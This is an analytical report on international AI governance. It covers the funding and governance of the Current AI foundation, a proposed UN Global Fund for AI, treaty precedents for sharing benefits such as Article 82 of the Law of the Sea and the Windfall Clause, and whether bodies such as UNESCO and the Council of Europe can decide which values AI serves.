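The founders announced $400 million at the start, but accounts differ on what kind of money this was. Kahn called it an "initial endowment", which normally means a sum that a foundation already owns and invests. The launch release calls it an "investment". Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reports that the money "would come from" governments, companies and philanthropies, which sounds more like a promise. In July 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described "total commitments" above $400 million, which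 is probably the most accurate description. Donors can pay a commitment in instalments or attach conditions to it, so the figure does not show how much money Current AI actually holds.

Stanciuc puts France's share at €100 million, which was about a quarter of the total at the exchange rate of the time. The launch release doesn't break the total down, so it is unclear what Google promised, or whether Nigeria promised any money.

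The total has hardly changed since. Current AI (2025) already claimed the backing of "over $400 million" in July 2025, a year before Stanciuc gave much the same figure. The long-term goal is $2.5 billion over five years, which would require about $2.1 billion more by early 2030. At the launch, the MacArthur Foundation said the partnership "aims to raise" the $2.5 billion. Stanciuc's article says the aim is to "mobilise" it. In development finance, that word often covers money other organisations spend on the same projects, so the goal will be easier to reach if Current AI counts that way. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, says Current AI "is mobilizing $2.5 billion", as though most of the money were on its way.

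Stanciuc, who drew partly on an interview in the technology publication TechCrunch, reported in July 2026 that Current AI had just started to spend, 17 months after its launch. She put its grants at $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments. Her article matches the launch release on the main facts, except that she lists DeepMind as a backer and the release lists Google, which owns DeepMind.

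### From data sets to a "public option"

Current AI set out to open up data sets in fields such as healthcare, education and the media, support open standards and tools that anyone can adapt, and make AI systems more accountable through transparency and audits. The launch release also lists "public engagement" under the accountability aim, while the MacArthur Foundation's version has "public oversight". Answering an AI company's survey would count as engagement, but oversight would give the public some power to correct the company.

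Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data rather than computing power. Much of the information needed for cancer research, for example, isn't on the internet, and governments hold some of it in forms the public can't easily use. He also wanted small models for particular tasks, because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias. The UN's Advisory Body had given much more weight to the shortage of computing power in developing countries. Tisné's argument about data is probably right for small models, which need few chips, but it works less well for a system meant to rival the largest ones.

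Current AI's ambitions have since moved towards such a system. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a "public option" for AI that anyone can use free of charge, like the World Wide Web. In *Open Source Is Mischief* (Graham), an interview for MIT Solve's podcast, she describes a strategy of "fund, build, bridge", which means giving grants to people who make public-interest technology, building an open alternative with partners from the hardware up to the applications, and connecting the separate projects into a movement. The founders had mostly described a grant-maker, but Bdeir now calls it "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once", and concedes that this makes it complicated to run.

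She also makes a more political argument to governments. Many worry that decisions in Washington could affect the American technology they rely on, so she presents open AI as a form of resilience. The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 gave them some reason to worry. But resilience can mean different things to different funders. President Emmanuel Macron said at the launch that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", and a French minister could be satisfied with that result even if nobody in Malawi used what the foundation funded.

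### Who decides

Kahn calls Current AI a foundation, Stanciuc calls it a nonprofit and Bdeir has called it a public-private partnership. The launch release calls it a partnership and does not name a country of registration, a board or anyone with the power to appoint one. It also specifies no seat, vote or minimum contribution for the country partners. They "committed to supporting the partnership", which a government could do with money, data or just a statement of support.

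In May 2025, Current AI announced an interim committee to lead it, and in July it advertised for its first chief executive. The job went to Bdeir, an engineer who had founded the electronics-kit company littleBits and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Bdeir started in January 2026, eleven months after the launch.

Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), a record of a session at the New Delhi summit, lists Tisné as Current AI's chair. When Current AI launched, he was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative and France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the Paris summit, so he had ties to two of the core funders and to the organisation they would fund. Perhaps only someone with those connections could have assembled the coalition. The connections also make written conflict-of-interest rules more important, and the launch release contains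 none.

Current AI exists partly to fund audits, and Google is a core partner. If a university asked Current AI to fund an audit of bias in Google's models, a published rule could keep Google out of the decision and protect the grant if Google complained. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a funder may object to a project or what would happen if it did. Google may never object, but no rule on grants can stop a funder that dislikes a decision from declining to contribute again.

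Current AI has authority only over how it uses the money it receives. It cannot make anyone contribute, and its grants give recipients no claim to a share of AI companies' earnings.

### The device shown in New Delhi

Current AI's first joint project was a handheld device that answers spoken questions in more than 22 languages without an internet connection. Current AI built the prototype in five or six weeks with Bhashini, an Indian government language technology programme, and showed it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI's English Problem and Why We Should Care* (2026), Bhashini began in July 2022 under India's IT ministry and has produced more than 350 open-source models. Many Indian languages have little digital text, so Bhashini had to create much of its own training data and sent translators into the field to collect it.

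The main application on the device is for people with impaired vision. A user takes a photograph, presses a button and asks a question about it in a language such as Hindi. One model turns the speech into Hindi text and another translates the text into English. A language model then uses the photograph and the translated question to generate an answer in English, which the translation model turns into Hindi and a speech model reads aloud. To fit all this on a small computer, Bhashini's engineers quantised the models, storing the numbers inside them less precisely. Asked in English what was on a table in front of it, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar.

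A Bhashini manager said on stage that quantisation had not reduced accuracy. That would be impressive, since he acknowledged that it usually does, but a few questions about sweets are a weak test. The reliance on English is a bigger limitation. A farmer in Bihar can speak her own language to the device, but an English-language model still interprets her question, using assumptions learned from its training data. If English has no good word for the crop she is asking about, the answer may be useless.

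*Making AI for everyone*, Current AI and Kalpa Impact's invitation to the session, promised communities "complete privacy and control". Local processing helps with privacy because the photographs need not leave the device. Control depends more on whether other people can build and change the device. The news site Rest of World reported in March 2026 that the partners planned to publish the full designs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also invited developers to create their own applications in a competition, for which Bhashini committed $110,000. The device runs on an Nvidia processor, although Current AI's lead engineer said other hardware would work too.

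Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone*, an Indian government notice, presents the session as a sign of India's commitment to inclusive AI. India can fairly claim much of the credit, since Bhashini supplied the language models and the prize money. Current AI contributed hardware and engineers, and helped turn the government's collection of models into a handheld device.

### Grants and a chatbot

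Culture Preservation, one of Current AI's grant programmes, supports AI that preserves and enriches cultures instead of making them more alike. It grew partly out of Bdeir's attempt to make a dinner invitation. She asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan, and got orange hummus, tiny portions and no water for guests who had not drunk all day. When she looked into the cause, she found that many images of the Arab world reflect how Western artists and colonial powers saw it.

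Current AI has also released Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot built with open-source developers in seven weeks. It is the first stage of a 12-month project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. The chatbot uses Apertus, a language model from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the model along with its training data and methods. EPFL says Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of the available open models.

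Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete their data with one click, and displays the tools it uses during a conversation. A company that earns money from attention would have little reason to add some of these features, so they are a small example of what different funding can change.

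### Is it worth having?

The best argument for Current AI is that companies neglect some useful work because they cannot earn much from it. For example, Bhashini has digitised Bheeli, an Indian tribal language that had no script. A company that paid for such work would probably recover little of the cost from the language's speakers. Once a public body has paid for the work and published the data, any developer can use the data without leaving less for others. Economists call such data a public good, which is a standard reason for governments or charities to fund it.

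Local knowledge can also make AI more accurate. An Indian official at the New Delhi session described tribal women in Jharkhand who labelled images to train an AI system. One of them pointed out that an insect the system would have treated as a pest was good for the plants. A model trained on the wrong label could lead farmers to kill the insect.

But India paid for the Bheeli data, and Swiss public institutions produced Apertus. Current AI mostly combines and extends what national programmes have made. That may be a sensible role for a small foundation, but it is less clear how it would lead to a complete alternative to the largest AI companies.

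The difference in size is enormous. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that year, as of their first-quarter results. That comes to about $83 million an hour, day and night:

- Current AI's initial $400 million would cover a little under five hours.
- If it raised all $2.5 billion and spent $500 million a year, each year's spending would cover about six hours.
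- The $3.2 million in grants would cover a little over two minutes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the four companies are buying data centres to serve paying customers worldwide, while Current AI can use models that others have built. Bhashini handles 15 million requests a day with only 200 graphics processors. And $500 million a year would fall within the range the Advisory Body thought its global fund needed, though Current AI does not reserve its money for poor countries.

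Bdeir responds to doubts about scale by saying of Alpha Chat that "we can do ambitious things if we collaborate towards a shared goal". The prototype took seven weeks, which is fast, but building a prototype costs less than running a chatbot for the public. The web could spread freely because it is mainly a set of shared rules for computers, and whoever puts up a page pays to host it. A chatbot needs computing power for every answer, so if a hundred million people used a free one, somebody would have to pay a large bill every month.

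Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues that "open source" does not meaningfully apply to AI systems. She discusses this in Computer Says Maybe's *Lingo Bingo at the India AI Summit*, a podcast episode about vague terms. Part of this objection does not apply to Apertus, because outsiders can examine its data as well as the finished model, but they would still need a supercomputer to train a new version.

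Current AI's corporate funders raise a different problem. Google is a core partner, and its parent company, Alphabet, is one of the four investors in the comparison. Before Bdeir joined Current AI, Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* called for a "parallel AI ecosystem" large enough to be a meaningful counterweight to the private one, and said it was not enough for companies to support "a few token 'AI for good' side projects". For Google, Current AI could easily be such a project. Contributing buys goodwill at little cost, and Google can stop paying if the alternative starts to take its customers.

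Bdeir replies that the backers are "not investors, they're funders". This addresses the worry that they expect a profit, but funders can have other reasons to want influence. Current AI could answer more fully by publishing what each funder has promised and paid, and the rules for decisions that affect a funder's business.

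## Does any body have the authority to distribute AI's benefits?

No body has the authority to distribute AI's benefits. Current AI, an existing fund, can give away only what its funders choose to contribute. The much larger fund that António Guterres wants for developing countries did not exist in December 2026. If governments created it, it would pay for training and computers, but it would not give any country a claim on AI companies' income.

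### The global fund, from 2024 to 2026

The General Assembly took up capacity-building a few weeks before the Advisory Body recommended a fund for it. In resolution 78/311, proposed by China and adopted on 1 July 2024, the Assembly encouraged states to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure and to give them a stronger voice in global AI governance. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that matters to China because of American restrictions on chip exports. The resolution doesn't specify an amount of money or assign tasks to particular donors, so a government could support it without spending anything.

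In the Compact that September, states asked Guterres for ways to finance this work. The United Nations tracks the request on its page *Objective 5.9*, where it has marked the first milestone, the submission of his report, as completed.

In the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, submitted in July 2025, Guterres sorted countries into five levels of AI maturity. Those at the bottom have unreliable power and internet connections, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy (84 per cent of the least developed countries had none in 2024). Private investors mostly avoid them because the returns are too low for the risk. He therefore proposed a Global Fund for AI, with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion, to bring a group of these countries up one level in two to four years. Countries at the next level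 have some computing power in their universities or ministries, a small pool of specialists and a few pilot projects in fields such as health or farming.

Even for that modest goal, $3 billion may be too little. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund raised the full $3 billion and split it equally among them, each would get about $33 million in total, or $8 million to $16 million a year. Fewer countries might qualify, which would raise each share.

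A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund's decisions, and independent experts would assess its investments. Guterres did not say how many seats each group would have or how the committee would vote. He also suggested that the fund could wind down once it had met its goals.

All the contributions would be voluntary. His most inventive idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, which he thought customers and shareholders would hardly notice. Raising $1 billion a year this way would require donations on transactions worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion. Online transactions do add up to that much.

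Guterres compared the idea to the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. The comparison leaves out the important difference that France and several other countries require passengers by law to pay the charge. He also described vaccine bonds, which investors buy because donor governments have signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. An AI bond on this model could also rest on binding pledges, but only from governments that chose to sign them.

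An African AI summit resolved in early 2025 to establish a $60 billion fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment. Guterres noted in his report that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

His own fund has the same problem. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN Geneva, 2026). That is true of a company the size of Amazon or Alphabet. According to the United Nations in India, he wanted the fund to build basic capacity, including skills, data and affordable computing power.

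On 1 July 2026, introducing the Panel's first report, Guterres promised to set out proposals "soon" to help countries build their capacity to deal with AI "and share in its rewards" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Sharing in the rewards could mean distributing AI's benefits. Later that month, he said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI and asked governments to support wider access to computing power, expertise and investment (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*).

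No detailed proposals seem to have followed. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has called for". In Bridgetown in November, he still referred to it as a proposal, by then under the narrower name Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The summit's closing text urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica notes, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep calling for the fund.

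The fund has not been set up, and there is no public record of anyone paying into it. The UN does have a small fund with a similar name. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) gives its total commitments as $8.6 million by March 2026, less than 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion target. That money covers the UN's digital work in general, from open-source software to a network of mayors. This fund is also raising money for the Panel and to help delegates from poor countries attend the Dialogue.

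The capacity development network that the Advisory Body proposed has done better, although it is not in the Compact. In July 2025 Guterres invited states to offer national centres for a UN-supported network, and by November 2026 it had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A government can nominate a university institute that it already pays for, which is much easier than paying into a new fund. It is less clear how much computing time or training the centres provide to people from other countries.

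### Why a grant is not a share

Suppose the fund existed and gave Lesotho $10 million. The health ministry could rent computing power, train 50 engineers and adapt an open model to answer nurses' questions in Sesotho. This would be capacity-building, and it could save lives. Some of the money would go to the foreign companies that rent out the computers. When the grant ended, Lesotho would have the engineers and the model but no right to a second grant.

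A benefit distribution rule might instead take 1 per cent of large AI companies' profits each year and divide it among countries by population and poverty. Lesotho would then receive money whether or not it used AI, and its government could spend the money on nurses' wages or give it directly to citizens. If the companies' profits doubled, Lesotho's payment would double too.

The grant can also teach people to run a model, which $10 million in cash does not do by itself. A country might well want both. But treating the two as interchangeable lets a government give a one-off grant and claim to have shared the gains.

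### The five parts of authority, for distribution only

The table shows which of the five parts of authority each body covered so far has over benefit distribution. Many of these bodies have real powers over other matters.

| Body | Named holder | Defined matter | Decision rule | Means to carry it out | Date or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None | Sharing is an aim | None | None | None |
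| Safety institutes and their network | None | None | None | None | None |
| AI Standards Exchange, UN technology office and capacity-building network | None | None | None | None | None |
| General Assembly | 193 states | May recommend a share | Vote | None over AI income | None |
| Security Council | 15 states | Peace and security | Nine votes and no veto | Binding decisions within that field | None for sharing |
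| Advisory Body | Finished its work in 2024 | Advice | "Majority consensus" | None | None |
| The Panel | 40 experts | May analyse options | None for choosing a share | None | None |
| The Dialogue | Governments | May discuss sharing | Probably consensus | None | Next meeting in May 2027 |
| UN working group on data | 54 members | May propose ways to share gains from data | None for payments | None | Report due by September 2027 |
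| Global fund for AI (proposed) | A steering committee, if states create one | Grants for capacity | Not yet specified | Voluntary gifts | None |
| Current AI | Its leadership | Its own grants | None published | Money from its funders | None |

Nothing in the "means" column would let a body collect money from an AI company that refused to pay. The other gaps would be easier to fill. For example, the General Assembly could choose a formula by majority vote next year, but the United States, where many of the companies that would pay are based, could ignore it.

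The data working group's proposals come closest to addressing how AI's benefits are distributed, but only a government or a contract with the data's supplier could make them enforceable.

### What a sharing rule looks like at sea

States have written a rule of this kind before. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives a coastal state rights over the oil, gas and minerals of its continental shelf, which can extend more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. Article 82 requires the state to pay for what it extracts beyond that distance.

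It pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 per cent of the value or volume of the output. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth year, where it stays. For a site producing $1 billion of oil a year, the payments would be:

| Year of production | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | Nothing |
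| 6 | 1% | $10 million |
| 7 | 2% | $20 million |
| 8 | 3% | $30 million |
| 9 | 4% | $40 million |
| 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| 11 | 6% | $60 million |
| 12 and every year after | 7% | $70 million |

The payments come to $280 million by the end of year 12 and $840 million by the end of year 20, when the site would have produced $20 billion of oil. The rate applies to output rather than profit, so the state can't reduce the bill by reporting high costs. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

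The state pays through the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica with about 170 members. The Authority must distribute the money among the parties to the convention by "equitable sharing criteria", with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked countries. Its Council recommends the criteria by consensus and its Assembly approves them. Article 82 therefore specifies who holds the authority, what it covers, how decisions are made and what triggers the payments. Enforcement is weaker because the Authority cannot seize a tanker, but a party that refuses to pay breaks a treaty. The United States has never joined the convention.

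No state appears to have paid anything yet. Canada is the most likely to pay first, because the Norwegian company Equinor plans to produce oil at Bay du Nord, about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland. If production began in the early 2030s, the first payment would be due later that decade, more than 50 years after states agreed on the rate. The Authority has not yet adopted criteria for dividing the money.

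Article 82 is untested because the event that starts the payments hasn't happened, so this evidence doesn't show that it has failed. Countries with wide continental shelves accepted the payments in return for recognition of their rights beyond 200 miles. An AI company already owns its models under national law, so other countries have less to offer it.

### Principles without a collector

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer in wording to the AI pledges. Under Article I, states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The treaty binds more than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, but it creates no body to decide what the benefit is or who has received it.

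States have mostly interpreted the duty for themselves. In 1996 the General Assembly declared that they were free to determine all aspects of their participation in space cooperation. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens rights to the resources they extract from asteroids and the Moon, with no duty to share the proceeds. The world has still gained a great deal from space. For example, anyone can use the signals of the American GPS satellites free of charge. This is a point in favour of voluntary sharing, although the United States could choose to stop providing them.

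Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to setting up an international regime once exploiting those resources "is about to become feasible". One purpose of the regime would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

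The postponement left the hardest decisions open, including the rate of payment. Nobody is responsible for declaring that exploitation is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. As mining gets closer, the countries able to do it will know better how much they would give up under a sharing rule, which will make their agreement harder to win.

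This timing problem is worse for AI, because companies are already selling advanced AI and governments can no longer write a rule before the industry exists. They could still write one before AI profits reach a large share of the world's income, while each government and company is uncertain how much it would have to pay.

### A share of vaccines

The most recent attempt at a sharing rule is the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025 by the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). Under its sharing system, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices.

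The details belong in an annex that governments planned to finish by May 2026 and were still negotiating that spring. Developing countries wanted enforceable contracts with the companies that use the samples and data, while some richer countries with large drug industries worried that strict terms would discourage research. The agreement can't open for signature until the Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it enters into force only after 60 ratifications. Manufacturers would then have to sign contracts with the WHO. The 20 per cent share is therefore still a plan, but it is much more specific than anything governments have written about AI.

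An older arrangement for influenza already works. Under a framework the Health Assembly adopted in 2011, companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories pay a total of about $28 million a year, and several have promised a share of their vaccines in a future flu pandemic. Although the framework is not a treaty, companies pay because the network has virus samples they need and the WHO can attach conditions to the use of those samples.

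This may be the most useful precedent for AI, because a body that controls something companies need can ask for payment even without a global treaty. Governments control access to their markets, and many also hold health records and other data that AI developers would like to use. allAfrica reports that Emmanuel Macron, in a video message at Bridgetown, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they gain access to markets. He was talking about safety, but governments could also require companies to share AI's benefits in return for market access. A large market such as the European Union would have a much better chance of imposing that condition than Barbados.

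### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020), the best-known proposal written specifically for AI, suggests that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Profits would be measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

The example works like income tax bands. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than it does now, and one company makes a $2 trillion profit.

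| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Last $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Total: $2 trillion | 10.45% on average | $209 billion |

The payment would be about 70 times what Guterres has asked for, or roughly $25 for each person on earth. If it went only to the poorest billion, each would get $209. But the clause would raise little money unless AI made a company far richer than any in history. A company with a profit of $160 billion, about what the oil company Saudi Aramco made in 2022, would owe $600 million.

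O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as an advantage. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing and may gain goodwill from the public, its employees and governments. If it does make those profits, it can afford to pay.

A company has less reason to sign a windfall clause as its success becomes more likely, because it then expects to pay more. It could also move profits to a sister firm that had not signed, unless the contract covered the whole group. A court might be unable to enforce the contract against a company that earned 2 per cent of the world's income and provided services the government depended on. No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

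OpenAI once had a rule with a similar purpose. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It removed the caps in a restructuring in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The stake could be worth more than the rights it replaced, since the caps were very high. But people outside the company had no claim of their own under either arrangement and no vote on the change.

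O'Keefe and colleagues also left open who would receive the money and who would make that decision. They proposed a way to collect it, but a separate institution would still have to distribute it.

### Other ways to share the gains

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues describe three ways countries might share AI's benefits: sharing resources such as computing power and data, helping people get access to AI systems, and transferring part of the financial proceeds. Governments have mostly discussed the first two at the summits and in the UN.

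A payment to Lesotho's treasury spreads no dangerous technology, whereas a powerful model that helps the country's hospitals might also help someone build a weapon, and chips can reach people who would misuse them. But a corrupt government can steal cash more easily than training, so a distribution rule would need conditions or direct payments to citizens.

Tax law offers a way to share AI profits without a new AI institution. Under Pillar One, a plan that countries negotiated through the OECD, states could tax part of a very large multinational's profit if it had customers there, even if it had no office. The plan covers a quarter of the profit above 10 per cent of revenue. An AI company with revenue of $200 billion and a profit of $80 billion would have $60 billion above that line, so other states could tax $15 billion of it. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, they would collect $3 billion a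 year, the same amount Guterres wants for his fund.

The plan divides this money by sales, so Germany would receive far more than Malawi. It has also stalled, because the treaty text, published in 2023, cannot take effect in practice without the United States, and the Trump administration rejected the OECD tax deal in January 2025. UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, with a protocol on cross-border services, and aim to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025. No AI body has a mandate to decide which country may collect money from a foreign company that sells digital services to its citizens, but the tax negotiators are working on that question.

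### Do cheap AI tools already spread the benefits?

AI's benefits may spread without a body to distribute them. More than a billion people use AI chatbots every week, many of them for free. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, and its developer can't take back the copy.

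Some historical evidence supports this objection. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, a rule for sharing profits would redistribute only a small share of the gains, and a badly designed one might slow the growth of the rest.

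A cheap product is a benefit, but it doesn't replace an income. Imagine a bookkeeper in Bridgetown who earns $20,000 a year and loses her job to an AI agent. She can use a free chatbot that might otherwise cost her $240 a year. Her former employer saves most of her salary, and its customers may pay slightly less, but her rent stays the same. Most consumers in Nordhaus's study lived in households that earned wages, and those wages rose considerably over the period. His result may not hold if AI replaces workers on a large scale, because people need an income to benefit from lower prices.

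Access is also uneven. The leading speech-recognition systems go wrong more than 60 per cent of the time in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, compared with under 6 per cent in English, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A Yoruba-speaking trader with a free voice assistant counts as one of the billion users, but she gets much less out of it than an English speaker does.

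Forecasts of AI's economic benefits for poor countries vary enormously. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years in the right circumstances. That is around 0.4 per cent a year, which is useful but would not transform the region. The World Bank has been far more hopeful, suggesting that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. Even this forecast therefore depends on more than cheap chatbots, and capacity-building could help with all three conditions.

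Users also have little say over the products they depend on. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". In Bridgetown, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a government should be able, as "a condition of the sale", to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency. This would protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but it would not stop an American company or the American government from cutting off a model that Barbados wanted to keep. Open models offer better protection against being cut off, provided the country has the computers to run them.

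Nobody knows yet whether the gains from AI will go mainly to users or to owners, and the forecasts the Panel collected differ too widely to settle the question. That uncertainty is a good reason not to tax AI companies heavily now. It is a weaker reason to reject a rule like the Windfall Clause, under which companies would pay almost nothing if prices fell as optimists expect and competition kept profits down.

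## Does any body have the authority to decide what values advanced AI should serve?

In Singapore, parents aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves can claim maintenance from their adult children through a tribunal. India has a similar law. In Sweden, the municipality provides care for old people who need it, and their children have no legal duty to pay.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that most governments will consult before they write laws. A country with no law on children's duties to their parents might ask the system which country's law to copy. The answer depends partly on costs, but also on what those duties should be, and cultures disagree about that. If a hundred governments ask similar questions, even slightly favoring one view could change family life in much of the world. The developer doesn't want to choose that view alone, so it goes to the international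 bodies and asks whose values the system should follow.

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape those decisions. But if a developer asked what values its AI should serve, no international body could settle the question.

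The Panel could explain which values current models' answers tend to reflect and compare ways of finding out what people in different countries want, but it is not allowed to recommend one. Governments at the Dialogue could discuss the question and perhaps call it a priority. The AI summits have no permanent office that could answer it, and their declarations are not binding.

### What UNESCO could reply

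UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the most detailed global text on the subject. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO can also adopt treaties, but a recommendation only obliges members to consider it and report on what they have done.

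Governments worked on the wording. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 48 states and two observers commented on a draft with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The final version has the same structure. The four values are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

Some of the rules that follow are definite. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A human should make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death. States should not give AI systems legal personality.

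The Recommendation is much less definite about conflicts between values. It acknowledges that they will occur and calls for a "contextual assessment" that respects proportionality and human rights. So UNESCO could tell the developer to assess the context and consult the people affected, but the Recommendation does not specify who makes the assessment or whose view prevails if those people disagree.

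UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the text as an "evolving framework" that gives societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". A country could therefore refuse to use an AI system if it disliked the system's advice on families, but it would have no say over what the system told its neighbours.

UNESCO's members could add a more precise rule by majority vote, but AI developers would still be free to ignore it unless national law required them to follow it.

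### Four phrases that sound like answers

Intergovernmental texts on AI tend to use the same few phrases about values. Each excludes something, at least as a matter of principle.

| Phrase | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored in human rights | Advice to torture prisoners or keep girls out of school | Which of two policies to prefer when both respect rights, such as Singapore's and Sweden's |
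| "Human-centric" | AI that pursues aims of its own at people's expense | Which people count for how much, including those not yet born |
| Cultural diversity | Treating one culture's customs as the only reasonable ones | What to do about a custom that harms some members of the culture |
| National sovereignty | An outside body that overrules a government at home | Who speaks for a divided country, and who decides about matters that cross borders |

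"Human-centric" is the vaguest of the four. A leaflet on UNESCO's Dutch website calls the Recommendation the "first global agreement on human-centric AI" and then describes it as serving both humanity and the environment. An AI system managing a river could fit that description whether it protected the fish for their own sake or only because people eat them.

Cultural diversity and national sovereignty can also conflict. If a government bans schools from teaching in a minority's language, it can appeal to sovereignty, while the minority can appeal to diversity. An AI system that had to respect both would need another rule to determine its answers about the ban.

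### The treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written the only treaty devoted to AI and human rights. Its members negotiated the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

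The Council of Europe (2026) calls its AI convention the first "legally binding treaty" of its kind. It is designed to be binding, but it did not yet bind anyone in October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from members. Even if all four had arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

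Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state has signed, and neither have China or India, so the convention could not settle a disagreement between the world's cultures even if every signatory ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration seems unlikely to seek ratification.

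States that ratify the treaty will have to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. They must apply principles such as dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and require ongoing risk assessments. They must also consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on some uses.

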